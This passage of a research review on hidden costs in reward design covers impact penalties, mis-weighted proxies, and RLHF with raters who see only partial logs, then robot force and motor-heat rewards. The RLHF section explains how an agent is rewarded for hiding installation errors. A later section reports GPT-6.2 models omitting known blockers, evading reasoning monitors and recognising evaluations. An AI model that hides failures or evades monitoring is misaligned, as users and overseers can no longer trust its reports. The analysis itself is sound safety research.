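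The guarantee also assumes that the system won't destroy resources for nothing. If it might, it could wreck an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in proxy reward, and the safest choice would be to switch it off at once. The guarantee further assumes that the system changes the world slowly enough for people to revise the proxy in time, and that it lets them do so.

Combining the two remedies reaches the best possible state. The designer puts the most and the least sensitive attributes in the proxy and freezes the others. In the example, the first proxy could be revenue plus diversity, with engagement and well-being frozen. Revenue rises from 1 to 5, diversity falls from 7 to 5, and utility goes up to 18. Doing the same with engagement and well-being then raises utility to 20.

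But the second step requires measuring community well-being, which the designers left out because they couldn't measure it. Neth objects more generally that to know which attributes are most sensitive, the designer has to measure all of them and know how much each one matters. A designer who could do that would hardly need a proxy. The method therefore works for hidden costs only once someone measures them, and raters who see only video can't tell the designer when motor heat has become the most urgent problem.

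### Penalising lost options

An *impact penalty* is an attempt to freeze the rest of the world without listing what is in it. The system pays for any change it makes beyond what would have happened anyway. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the total reward at each step as:

task reward − β × d(s; s′)

Here s is the state the system has produced, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far apart they are, and β sets the weight of the penalty. A robot that can walk around a vase should do so, because breaking it saves only a few seconds. A robot making an omelette should still break the eggs, because the task reward outweighs the penalty.

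Their measure of distance, *relative reachability*, counts lost options:

d(s; s′) = (1/N) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over all N possible states x, and R(s; x) measures how easily the system could get from s to x, on a scale from 0 to 1. Only losses in reachability count, so opening up new options earns nothing.

Suppose a room contains four vases, which a robot can break but not mend. Ignoring the robot's position, the vases have 16 possible combinations of broken and intact, all reachable while every vase is intact. The penalty is the fraction of these combinations that the robot can no longer reach. Breaking one vase leaves 8 reachable, for a penalty of 8/16, or 0.5. Breaking all four leaves only one, for a penalty of 15/16, or about 0.94. An older measure, which checks only whether the robot can return to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty of 1 in both cases, so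 after the first vase, breaking the others adds no further penalty.

The main weakness of relative reachability is that it gives every state equal weight, so the penalty for breaking the first vase is 0.5 whether it is an heirloom or a jam jar. Counting lost options also misses some hidden costs. A robot that can always recharge loses no options by wasting energy, at least if R ignores how long recharging takes. Worn gears do remove options, but the penalty includes this loss only if the system's description of the world includes the condition of its gears. Outside a toy problem, nobody can list all the states to average over.

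The choice of baseline also causes problems. If s′ is the starting state, the system has a reason to stop people from changing anything. In one of the paper's grid worlds, it took a dish off a sushi conveyor belt to keep a customer from eating it. If s′ is the world in which the system had never acted, it may undo its good work. In another grid world, it earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt, then put the vase back to be smashed because the vase would have broken without it. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step, and by simulating what happens afterwards to catch delayed damage. They tested this only in simple grid worlds and don't claim it is a complete solution.

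### Mentioning everything with the wrong weights

A reward that includes every attribute people care about can still fail if it trades them off at the wrong rate. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies of this kind, which rise with every attribute but weight them incorrectly. In one example, a restaurant agent values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Depending on the weights, it may serve as many meals as possible and give up on satisfaction entirely.

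Their theorem concerns the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states in which nothing can improve without something else getting worse. When the range of possible states is bounded, some proxy of this kind drives utility down to a given level if and only if some state on the frontier has utility that low.

The recommender's frontier includes (10, 0, 0, 0), which has a utility of 10. Optimizing a proxy that gave revenue a weight of 100 and each of the other attributes a weight of 1 would end at about (10.0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), with a utility of 10.3. That is worse than the 14.1 from leaving out diversity and well-being. A cost given far too little weight in the reward can therefore grow almost as much as one that is missing.

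When the reward includes every attribute, the system ends up on the frontier, where there is no pure waste. So any positive weight on a cost is eventually enough to stop two motors from pushing against each other for no benefit. The weight has to be about right only where there is a trade-off.

Cross and colleagues also prove that, in a continuous world, a proxy can match people's values almost everywhere and still have a narrow spike at the worst possible state. A strong enough optimiser will find that spike. They acknowledge that they have not shown such proxies to be likely. They favour limits on optimisation, such as *quantilizers*, which pick at random from the best few per cent of actions instead of always taking the top one.

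## Software installation with hidden error messages

The omitted-attribute model in the previous section leaves out raters' guesses about what they can't see. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues model these guesses to work out when RLHF rewards a system for hiding a failure and when it rewards a system for wasting effort on proof of success.

The main example is an agent that installs software by typing commands. The rater sees only a log of the commands' output. The agent first installs drivers for an Nvidia graphics card. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on the card. The CUDA installation sometimes fails. If the agent adds `2>/dev/null` to the command, any error messages are discarded. The log still shows a message if the installation succeeds, but it shows nothing if the installation fails.

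### What the rater believes

Let s be everything that happened in one run, and o the log it produced. The *return*, G(s), is the total reward for the run according to the rater's own values. A rater who has only the log must consider which runs could have produced it. The rater's belief, B(s | o), is the probability the rater gives to run s after reading log o. The model assumes that raters value a log at the average return of the runs that might lie behind it:

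value of log o = Σ B(s | o) × G(s), summed over all runs s

Raters then choose between logs by the Bradley–Terry formula, using these values as scores. Standard RLHF treats the choices as judgements of the runs themselves, so it gives each run the value of its log. The paper calls this learned return G_obs. With enough comparisons, RLHF favours the policy with the highest average G_obs, the one whose logs look best to the rater.

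### Hiding a failed installation

Installing the drivers earns 1 point, installing CUDA earns another 10, and a failed attempt loses 5. If the agent hides a failure, it loses a further r points, because the rater dislikes concealment. The table uses r = 1. When a log mentions only the drivers, h is the probability the rater assigns to the agent having hidden a failure.

| After installing the drivers | True return | Value of the log |
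|---|---|---|
| The agent stops | 1 | 1 − 6h |
| CUDA installs, with either command | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA fails and the error appears | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA fails and the agent hides the error | −5 | 1 − 6h |

Hiding a failure produces the same log as stopping, so the evaluator gives both the same value, h × (−5) + (1 − h) × 1 = 1 − 6h, where h is the probability the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure after seeing that log. Showing the error gets −4, so hiding it scores higher whenever h is below 5/6. If hiding carries an extra penalty of r instead of 1, the threshold is 5/(5 + r).

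Suppose that CUDA installs successfully half the time and that h is 0.5. Showing any errors gives a true average return of 3.5, and hiding them gives 3. But raters value the logs of the agent that hides errors at 4.5 on average, so RLHF selects hiding. Even a rater who is 80% sure that the agent hid a failure values the log at −3.8, slightly above the −4 for a visible error.

If h is above 5/6, RLHF selects the agent that shows its errors. This is the best policy if the installation succeeds more than one third of the time; below that rate, it isn't worth attempting. A larger penalty for concealment lowers the threshold for h, to 0.5 when r = 5 and 0.2 when r = 20. However, raters only apply the penalty when they suspect a hidden error.

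Lang and colleagues call this failure *deceptive inflation*. The overestimation error of a run is the amount by which its log's value exceeds its true return, or zero if it doesn't. A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if its average overestimation error and average G_obs are both higher. In the example, each hidden failure appears to have a return of −2 when its true return is −5, an overestimation of 3. Hidden failures occur in half the runs, so the average overestimation error is 1.5. The agent that shows its errors has an average of zero. As with the robot hand in front of the camera, deceptive inflation doesn't require an intention to deceive.

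### Printing needless detail

In the second example, the agent installs Python and can then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default the NumPy installation prints only errors, so a successful installation prints nothing. A "verbose" option prints a long log that the rater would rather not read.

Compared with installing Python and stopping, a successful quiet installation is worth 5 points, a successful verbose one, with its long record, is worth 5 − r, and a failure of either kind loses 1. If r = 1 and half of the installations succeed, the quiet installation averages 2 points, the verbose one 1.5, and stopping 0.

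Suppose a rater reads a log that mentions only Python, and let d be the probability the rater assigns to NumPy having been installed quietly. The rater values that log at 5d whether the agent installed NumPy or did nothing. A quiet attempt can therefore never look better than stopping, and it looks worse when it fails. So whatever the rater believes, RLHF never selects the quiet installation, although it is the best policy.

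The behavior RLHF selects instead depends on whether 5d is above or below 1.5, which puts the threshold at d = 0.3. Above it, the agent stops after installing Python and gets credit for work it didn't do, which is deceptive inflation. Below it, the agent installs NumPy and prints the long record.

Printing the record is an example of *overjustification*. The underestimation error of a run is the amount by which its true return exceeds the value of its log, or zero if it doesn't. A policy overjustifies relative to a reference policy if its average underestimation error and true return are both lower. With d = 0.1, a quiet success looks worth 0.5 instead of 5, so the quiet policy has an average underestimation error of 2.25. Printing the long record removes this error but lowers the true return by half a point. The paper compares this to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting going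 through last week's work, which informs the supervisor but leaves no time to plan.

The formal definition of overjustification is broader than the name suggests. With d = 0.9, it also covers the agent that stops after Python, even though that agent shows the rater nothing extra. The agent qualifies because its true return is lower than the quiet installation's, and raters slightly underestimate the quiet installation but not this agent.

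### Why one of the two must happen

Theorem 4.5 generalises from these examples. It assumes *deterministic observations*, meaning that the same state always produces the same display. Under this assumption, if RLHF selects a policy that is not truly optimal, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to any truly optimal policy that RLHF would not select.

The reason is simple bookkeeping. The apparent return of any policy is its true return, plus the average overestimation, minus the average underestimation:

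J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

For the agent that hides errors, J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻ = 3 + 1.5 − 0 = 4.5. RLHF's policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly optimal policy, so it must have a higher E⁺ or a lower E⁻. Deceptive inflation is when a policy has both a higher E⁺ and a higher J_obs than the optimal policy. If it has a lower E⁻ and a lower J, this is called overjustification.

The bookkeeping also works for random displays, but the theorem requires deterministic ones because they ensure that standard RLHF learns G_obs. If the same run could produce several different logs, the raters' choices would average over them, and the Bradley–Terry fit would generally differ somewhat from G_obs.

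The result also covers direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains a policy on people's choices without a separate reward model. The result does not give the size of the loss, which may be small. Overestimation alone also does not prove that a better policy was available. The paper's appendix includes one case in which raters overestimate an optimal policy, and another in which they underestimate a policy that is not optimal. A developer who finds that raters overrate an agent's work therefore still has to check whether the agent could have done better.

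### What suspicion buys

Asking raters to be more suspicious seems an obvious remedy, and in the CUDA example with a success rate of one half it works. But suppose that the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, so that the agent should install the drivers and stop. With r = 1, the average returns are:

| Policy | True return | Apparent return, h = 0.5 | Apparent return, h = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
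| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, show errors | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | −3.4 | −0.7 | −2.9 |

An agent trained on the more trusting rater's feedback hides its failures. With the more suspicious rater, the agent openly attempts an installation that fails nine times out of ten, because stopping looks too much like a concealed failure to that rater. The second agent's true return is 0.9 points higher than the first's, but still 3.5 points below the best policy's.

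RLHF would not select stopping here at any level of suspicion. A hidden attempt produces either the same log as stopping or a visible success, so it always looks better on average. Suspicion helps more in the NumPy example, where it raises the true return from 0 to 1.5 out of a possible 2. It seems to help most when good work leaves a clear record and least when the right choice is to do nothing.

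Raters would not need to be generally suspicious if they knew exactly how the agent behaved. The paper shows that J_obs equals J for a rater who knows the policy and reasons perfectly about it. For example, if the agent always attempts CUDA, a log that mentions only the drivers must omit a failure, so h should be 1.

Real raters are more likely to form their beliefs from earlier versions of the agent. An untrained agent may often stop early, so raters can reasonably assume at first that this is why a log shows no errors. If training then teaches the agent to hide errors, the raters' old choices remain in the data, and the new logs look the same as those from an agent that stopped early. Collecting fresh comparisons during training helps only if something alerts the raters, such as a sudden absence of error messages.

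### Feedback that fits more than one reward

A developer could account for the raters' beliefs when fitting the reward, instead of trying to change them. But even if the developer knows the exact probabilities in B, the raters' choices still depend only on the average values of the logs. If a change to the return function leaves all these averages the same, no comparison can reveal it.

Theorem 5.2 describes every return function that would produce exactly the same choices as the true one, G:

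G̃ = G + G′ + c, where G′ is in ker B ∩ im Γ

The constant c doesn't affect which policy is best. The set ker B contains the functions whose average under the rater's belief is zero for every log. The set im Γ contains the functions that can arise from adding up rewards state by state. Their overlap is the *ambiguity*. If it contains only zero, enough comparisons identify the true return up to c, but otherwise even unlimited comparisons can't.

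The CUDA example is ambiguous because a successful installation produces the same log with or without `2>/dev/null`. The true value of either success is 10 points. If the rater considers the two equally likely, the rater's choices establish only that their values average 10, so 9 and 11 would fit just as well, as would 0 and 20. With a success rate of one half, assigning 9 points to success with the ordinary command and 11 to success with the one that hides errors is enough to reverse the true ranking, because hiding errors then has an average return of 3.5 and showing them has 3.

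Here the developer models the rater correctly, unlike in the example of the two gaits, but the data fit both a good reward function and a bad one.

The NumPy example leaves no ambiguity about what each outcome is worth, because only the log that mentions just Python has more than one explanation. Comparisons among the other logs show what stopping after Python is worth. If the Python-only log looks worth 0.5 more than stopping after Python, and the developer knows the rater's d is 0.1, then a quiet success must be worth 0.5/0.1, or 5 points.

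### Three successes out of four

Lang and colleagues tried this correction on a simulated rater with r = 1. They trained reward models on all 28 pairs of distinct runs, using the rater's exact choice probabilities, then computed the best policy for each learned reward.

| Task and success rate | Rater's belief | Best policy | Standard RLHF | With the rater's view modelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 0.5 | h = 0.5 | Show errors | Hide errors | Hide errors |
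| CUDA, 0.1 | h = 0.9 | Stop | Show errors | Stop |
| NumPy, 0.5 | d = 0.9 | Install quietly | Stop | Install quietly |
| NumPy, 0.5 | d = 0.1 | Install quietly | Print the record | Install quietly |

Standard RLHF failed in all four settings, and modelling the rater's view gave the optimal policy in three. The researchers attribute the remaining failure to the ambiguity in the CUDA example, which let the learner settle on a reward that fitted the choices but favoured hiding. The second row has the same ambiguity, and they consider the success there luck, so their theory explains only the two NumPy successes.

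Those successes depended on knowing the rater's belief. The paper proves that, when there is no ambiguity, sufficiently small errors in the assumed belief cause only small errors in the learned return. But the assumed belief may have to be quite accurate. Suppose that, in the last row of the table, the developer thinks d is 0.2 instead of 0.1. The calculation then puts a quiet success at 0.5/0.2, or 2.5 points, and a success with the long record at 4, so the corrected method would go back to printing the record. To avoid this, the developer's estimate of d would have to be below 0.125. With the trusting rater in the third row, any estimate of d would still lead to the quiet installation.

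It is hard to see how a developer would obtain such estimates for real raters, whose beliefs differ from person to person. The researchers point out that nobody forms beliefs about the complete state of a complicated computer system. They suggest modelling people's expectations about the few features those people care about, or training a model to predict people's beliefs.

The examples are tiny, with three steps per run and a handful of possible states, and the simulated rater calculates averages that a person would not. The researchers consider this assumption optimistic because they expect real raters' other errors to do at least as much harm. Theorem 4.5 assumes less than the correction does, because it holds for any rater belief and the developer doesn't need to know that belief. But it still assumes that raters average over possibilities and that training finds the best policy for the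 learned return. Experiments in which people rate text and programs, covered in the section on chat answers, give better evidence of what people reward.

A much simpler solution in these toy examples is to show the rater the commands as well as the log. A rater who saw `2>/dev/null` and no success message would know that the installation had failed. But real agents may produce thousands of lines of commands and output, so raters could still miss the important one. The paper also mentions that developers could combine many cheap judgements of logs with a few expensive ones based on full information, or let raters question the system about what happened. The latter requires a way to get truthful answers from the system, which the paper describes as an unsolved problem.

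### When the learner can't see everything

In these examples, the agent knows the full state of the computer, and only the rater has a limited view. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, instead study a learner that itself has a limited view. A chat assistant, for instance, sees what a user types but not the user's goals or mood.

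The learner estimates the hidden state from what it observes, using a learned model of how that state changes. It then fits a Bradley–Terry reward to people's comparisons, using the estimates in place of the true states. An error in the learned model distorts the estimates, which distort the reward.

Zolnouri and Cayci prove a limit on the resulting error in the reward. One part of the limit shrinks as people supply more comparisons. Another comes from the inexact model of the hidden state, and more comparisons don't remove it. A further part comes from a mathematical adjustment that keeps the fit stable. Developers may therefore do better to spend money on finding out what the hidden state was than on labels.

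The proof also requires that errors in the estimates don't build up too quickly. The limit on the expected error after t steps is:

c × (1 − αᵗ)/(1 − α)

Here c reflects the new error introduced at each step, and α, which must be below 1, measures how strongly earlier errors carry over. With α = 0.5 the limit never exceeds 2c, and with α = 0.9 it can approach 10c.

For α to be below 1, the influence of past hidden states generally has to fade fairly quickly. If observations identify the state almost perfectly, any two states must lead to next-step probabilities that overlap by more than three quarters. Software installation fits this condition poorly, because a computer with the drivers installed and one without them stay different. The guarantee would not apply, though the method might still work, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

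### Agents that report on their own work

Lang and colleagues imagine a future system that manages someone's money and falsely assures them that their investments are growing. But in their model, the state of the computer determines the messages the rater sees, which leaves out a complication that matters for current agents. Coding agents already describe their own work to users, and a user who reads only the description depends on the agent to mention what went wrong.

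In November 2026, OpenAI reported a problem of this kind in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The two new models scored about the same as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The accompanying *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this behaviour "Blocker Deception".

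A missing file that the agent doesn't mention is like an installation error sent to `/dev/null`: the user sees no sign of failure and may assume the work went well. The overview quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the obstacles as "known", so the models had the information and left it out.

The finding does not prove that raters' limited view caused the omissions. To test for deceptive inflation, OpenAI would need to compare models trained with and without feedback from people who saw only the final report, and measure how far each group overestimated the work. The omissions might instead result from shorter reports, since OpenAI advertises that the new models use fewer output tokens, the units of text a model produces.

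OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions in Codex, its coding agent. This suggests that the models can often report obstacles when told to, and adding instructions is much easier than estimating what every user believes. Some omissions remain, so a user who reads a report that mentions no obstacles can't tell whether there were any.

Developers can also look for omissions by having a monitor read a model's written reasoning, which shows more than the final report does. But according to the overview that Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitoring in some tests, and showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated. A model that recognises a test may report obstacles more faithfully there than in ordinary use, so the measured rate of omissions could be too low. Checking directly for the missing file would avoid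 both problems, at least for obstacles that a developer thinks to check for.

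## Contact force and motor heat in robots

Force and heat in a robot are easier to check than an error message that an agent has discarded, because sensors can record them while a camera films the robot. Researchers can then compare the video with the measurements to work out how much of the force and heat was visible.

### Reading force from video

In *Can Visual World Models See Force?*, Tristram, Killeen and Navab (2026) made this comparison for contact force. They tested 13 models that process images or video, including some that generate video and some that control robots. The footage came from two datasets with synchronised force measurements. In Hoi!, a person opens drawers, doors and cabinets with a gripper that records force. RH20T is much larger and shows people remotely operating robot arms with wrist-mounted force sensors in more than 140 tasks.

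None of the models had learned from force measurements. The team left each one unchanged and trained only a small readout on its *features*, the numbers a model uses internally to represent each patch of an image. The readout takes a weighted sum of each patch's features and uses the highest sum as its force estimate. It is too simple to learn much physics itself, so a good estimate would mean the model already represented force in an accessible form.

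Detecting contact was the easiest part. Given one moment with contact and one without, the best readout on RH20T gave the higher estimate to the moment with contact 76% of the time. That is only 8 percentage points better than a method that ignored the video and used the average force for each task, which scored 68%.

The models were worse at following how force rose and fell. The best correlation within a contact was 0.53 on Hoi! and 0.20 on RH20T. On Hoi!, most models placed the peak within about a quarter of a second of the true peak in fewer than 40% of contacts, compared with 22% for a random guess.

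The amount of force was the hardest thing to estimate. The best model, V-JEPA 2.1, explained 17% of the variance in contact force on Hoi! and 13% on RH20T. The 17% result reduces the typical (root-mean-square) error by only about 9% compared with always guessing the average. That result came from a camera on the gripper, and with the dataset's other camera, every model did worse than guessing the average. Errors were largest at high forces, which are the most likely to break something. In the top tenth of forces, even the best readouts were off by more than 6 newtons.

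Extra training on robot footage did not reliably improve force tracking. Four of the models were versions of another model with this extra training, and three of them tracked force no better than the originals. The fourth did better on Hoi! but not on RH20T. Training directly on force labels worked better. Fine-tuning V-JEPA on force measurements from RH20T raised the variance explained by its last layer from 10% to 23%. The tuned model also tracked force better on Hoi! without further training, with a correlation of 0.21 instead of 0.03, although its estimates in newtons were very inaccurate.

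Reward models for robots increasingly build on pretrained vision and video models. These results suggest that such a reward model would initially measure force poorly, and that labels from raters who judge appearance would do little to improve it. The footage must still have contained force information that the first readout didn't capture, because V-JEPA explained more than twice as much variance after training on force labels.

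### What people can judge

People can infer some forces from movement, but Tristram and colleagues did not test people. The review *Predictive Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way* describes an experiment in which participants watched films of a person or a humanoid robot handling an object. The object always looked the same, but its weight varied from 100 to 400 grams. Participants judged the weight as accurately from the robot's movements as from the person's. However, the experimenters had programmed the robot to move differently with heavier objects, as people do, which a trained policy would not necessarily do.

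Raters also differ in skill. In *Sensorimotor expertise influences perceptual weight judgments during observation of a sport-specific gesture*, powerlifters judged the weight of a barbell on video more accurately than non-experts did. Their advantage disappeared when the lifter lifted his maximum, probably because his trembling made the effort obvious to everyone. Untrained raters may therefore have the most trouble when the effort is high but not yet extreme.

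Some raters already score force from video. In *Laypersons versus experienced surgeons in assessing simulated robot-assisted radical prostatectomy*, crowd workers and surgeons watched simulated operations and rated "force sensitivity" from 1 to 5, along with four other skills. The researchers treated the surgeons' ratings as the gold standard, but two groups watching the same video can agree and both be wrong about the force. *Crossover-effects in technical skills between laparoscopy and robot-assisted surgery* notes that rating forms of this kind give limited quantitative information about what the instruments do to tissue.

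### Making force visible

A robot's design can make force easier to see. In *Robot Learning with Visual Predicted Force*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a gripper with soft fingers that visibly bend under load. They filmed the fingers pressing on a force sensor for 47.5 minutes and trained a model to estimate force from the bending. In three test recordings, the model's average error was 0.91 newtons, against 4.20 for an estimate based on the motor's current. So a calibrated camera can measure force more accurately than a crude instrument like motor current, at least when it has a close view of a part that bends. A rigid gripper would bend much less, which would give the camera much less evidence of force.

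Touch sensors can detect contact without a camera. In *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026), robots with touch sensors but no wrist camera succeeded more often on three contact-heavy tasks than robots with a wrist camera but no touch sensors. The difference was statistically significant on two of the three tasks. The experiments used only one type of robot and one training seed.

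A reward can also use touch. In *TaRL*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) argue that rewards learned from video leave grasp stability and applied force largely unobserved. They trained a reward model on touch recordings of successful and failed attempts, then added its output to an ordinary task reward. The success rate rose from 34% to 56% for threading a nut in simulation and from 37% to 97% for picking up a real cube.

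This reward still does not penalise excessive force. Before training, the team divided each recording by its largest reading, which helps the reward model generalise to new objects but removes the absolute force. A firm grip and a crushing grip that produce the same pattern therefore get the same reward. A developer who wants to keep a robot from crushing fruit would have to keep the force readings in newtons and penalise excessive force separately.

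### A cost that arrives half an hour late

A gripper applies its force while the camera is running, but a motor may overheat half an hour after a clip ends because of how the robot walked during it.

The heat in a motor's windings grows with the square of the torque and escapes slowly from a compact leg. To prevent damage, the robot shuts down when any one motor gets too hot. On the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot weighing about 16 kg, the limit is around 86 °C. Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) report in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion* that an unmodified Go2 walking at 1 metre per second in a 27 °C room shut down after about two hours, with charge left in its battery. Better cooling helps but adds weight and cost. The humanoid that beat the human half-marathon record in April 2026 had liquid-cooled leg motors.

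Reinforcement learning usually divides practice into *episodes*, short runs that each start afresh. For walking robots, an episode may last 20 seconds. If a worse gait produces 10 watts more heat in one motor, that adds 200 joules over the episode. A Go2 motor needs about 421 joules to warm by one degree, so it ends the episode less than half a degree hotter. If the robot kept walking, the same 10 watts would eventually make the motor roughly 20 degrees hotter. A penalty on the motor's temperature would reflect almost none of that difference during training.

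Raters would have the same difficulty even if the screen showed the motor's temperature. In a 1.5-second clip, the extra 10 watts would warm the motor by only about 0.04 °C. If the robot with the better gait had been walking longer before its clip began, its motor could also be the hotter of the two. A useful display would have to show the temperature the motor would eventually reach if the robot kept walking that way.

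### Predicting the final temperature

Ségas and colleagues based their reward on that final temperature. For a single motor, a simplified version of their model is:

C × (rate of warming) = P − g × (T − T_room)

Here C is the motor's heat capacity, P is the heat it produces in watts, T is its temperature, and g measures how easily heat escapes. The motor stops warming when the heat escaping equals the heat produced:

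T_final = T_room + P/g

This formula does not include the heat capacity or the starting temperature. P depends on torque and joint speed, which the policy can change within a single stride. If a new gait produces less heat, the predicted final temperature falls almost immediately, although the motor takes tens of minutes to reach that temperature.

On a real robot, the motors also warm one another. The team modelled the Go2 as a network of 13 connected points, one for each of its 12 motors and one for the body. Heat enters the network from the windings, friction and electronics. It flows between neighbouring points and out to the air, faster when the robot is moving. Solving 13 linear equations gives all the final temperatures. This takes microseconds, so the team could do it at every step for every simulated robot.

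They fitted the network to two recordings of one robot, each more than four hours long, covering periods of rest and different speeds, loads and stances. Temperatures alone could not determine the model's values, because doubling every heat source, heat capacity and heat flow leaves the temperature curves unchanged. They therefore measured the robot's electrical power first. When they skipped this step, the model estimated idle power at 18 watts, but the robot drew 44. The full model had 22 fitted values. On 21 recordings outside the fit, some from a second robot, its error averaged less than 1 °C.

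The reward then has to turn 12 predicted temperatures into one penalty. The team converted each to a score, z, which is 0 at 40 °C or below, 1 at 80 °C, and continues to rise in proportion above that. They combined the scores as follows:

penalty = ((z₁²⁰ + z₂²⁰ + … + z₁₂²⁰) / 12)^(1/20)

Raising the scores to the 20th power makes the hottest motors dominate. Two invented gaits show the difference from an ordinary average:

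| Predicted final temperatures | Average score | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One motor at 90 °C, the others at 50 °C | 0.33 | 1.10 |
| All twelve motors at 60 °C | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Penalising the average motor temperature would favour the first gait, which would shut the robot down. The team's penalty favours the second gait. Penalising only the highest temperature would also favour the second, but would not reward the policy for cooling the second-hottest motor. Penalising differences between motors would be worse, because a policy could reduce those differences by warming the cool motors.

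In the model, the motors cool more at higher speeds, so a policy might lower its penalty by walking faster than instructed. To prevent this, the team calculated cooling in the reward from the commanded speed, not the actual speed.

### Nineteen minutes and 174

Carrying 5 kg at 1 metre per second, a robot running the baseline policy shut down after 19 minutes and 1.1 km. With the thermal policy, it walked for 174 minutes and 10.0 km before the battery ran out, and its hottest motor stayed 14 °C below the limit. The room was 4 °C cooler for the baseline, which should have helped it. Without a load, on a factory circuit with stairs and ramps, the baseline lasted 25 laps and the thermal policy 47. The thermal policy receives no temperature readings.

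The thermal policy also used less power, 142 watts against the baseline's 244. At those rates, the baseline used about 77 watt-hours before it shut down, less than a fifth of the roughly 412 that the thermal policy used. With 412 watt-hours, the baseline could have run for about 101 minutes if it hadn't overheated. So a little over half of the extra running time came from avoiding the shutdown, and the rest came from using less power.

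A much simpler penalty might have achieved a good part of this. In simulation, the team also trained a policy with a strong penalty on squared torque, similar to the one that the 2017 experiments removed. With a 5 kg load in a 30 °C room, the model predicted these temperatures for the hottest motor:

| Policy | Predicted final temperature |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 131 °C |
| Baseline with a strong torque penalty | 80 °C |
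| Thermal policy | 72 °C |

The torque penalty accounts for 51 of the 59 °C difference between the baseline and the thermal policy. The endurance runs compared only those two, so they don't show how long the torque-penalised robot would have lasted. It might also have emptied its battery before overheating, but with little margin. With the load, the thermal policy's predicted final temperature was 4.6 °C higher on the real robot than in simulation, and the same gap would put the torque-penalised robot at about 85 °C, just below the limit.

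On difficult stairs in simulation, the thermal policy followed the commanded velocity 18 to 19% less accurately than the baseline. The difference was only 0.02 to 0.03 metres per second, so a rater would probably miss it. The difference in posture was much easier to see. The baseline walked in a crouch, while the thermal policy kept its legs straighter, which reduces the torque on the calf motors. A rater who preferred an upright robot would have favoured the cooler gait without knowing about the heat.

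No raters helped train the baseline. Its reward was a hand-coded formula, as were the baseline rewards in the other learned-policy studies of heat described below. The formula penalized joint power and uneven power between joints, but the robot still overheated. These studies are evidence of a hidden cost and a remedy for it, but they don't show that human feedback caused the cost or would make it worse. Testing this would require training walking policies on raters' choices and running them until they stopped.

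### Giving the policy a thermometer

Another approach is to let the policy read the motor temperatures. Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, published this method in March 2026. They trained a policy for the Unitree A1, an older four-legged robot, and penalised it whenever a motor broke the following rule:

rate of warming ≤ γ × (T_max − T)

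T_max was 60 °C, and γ is a positive constant. The rule allows a cool motor to warm quickly, prevents a motor at 60 °C from warming at all, and requires a hotter one to cool down. It uses the rate of warming because that rate responds to torque at once, unlike the temperature. With a 3 kg load at 1 metre per second, the baseline stopped after about 7 minutes because a knee motor overheated. With the new policy, the robot walked for about 27 minutes, until its battery was empty. These times aren't comparable with those for the Go2, because the robots, batteries and loads differ.

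The right-hand side of the rule barely changes during a 20-second episode, so the penalty depends heavily on how hot the motors were at the start. The policy would rarely encounter the limit if most simulated robots started cool, so the team started the motors at random temperatures, from a few tens of degrees below 60 °C to 10 °C above it. Ségas and colleagues also object that the rate of warming is a poor measure of a gait, because the same gait heats a cold motor quickly but barely heats one near its final temperature.

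Qian and colleagues also acknowledge that their policy held a cautious posture even when the motors were cool, which made it worse on steep slopes and stairs. Wan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance*, found that a robot whose policy could already cross difficult terrain ended up standing still after they continued the policy's training there with a temperature penalty.

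One solution is to keep an ordinary walking policy unchanged and train a second policy to correct its commands as the motors warm up. In a test on a 650-metre outdoor path with stairs, slopes and a 3 kg load, the robot's motors overheated under the ordinary policy after about 5 minutes, before the halfway point. With a single policy that received temperature readings, the robot fell on the stairs. With the two policies combined, it finished the path in about 13 minutes, with every motor below 50 °C.

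When the motors were hot, the corrections made the robot more likely to veer off course. In simulated stair trials that started with the motors at 58 °C, the robot veered off course about 70% of the time under the combined policy, partly because of corrections meant to stop the motors from heating further. The motors overheated in about 70% of high-temperature trials under the ordinary policy, compared with less than 10% under the combined policy.

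Without temperature readings, the policy of Ségas and colleagues can't take advantage of cool motors or detect that a motor is already close to its limit. It uses a gentle gait, despite the drawbacks, even on a two-minute errand. The predicted final temperature is also calculated as if the robot will keep walking in the same way, so it overstates the danger of a short burst of effort. Ségas and colleagues plan to add a controller that adjusts the robot's speed using live predictions.

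### Why total energy is the wrong measure

An energy penalty, such as the one that gave Fu and colleagues natural-looking gaits, adds up consumption across all the joints, but a robot shuts down when its hottest motor overheats. *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W* (Matsuzawa, Irie and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of how total consumption and the temperature of the hottest motor can diverge.

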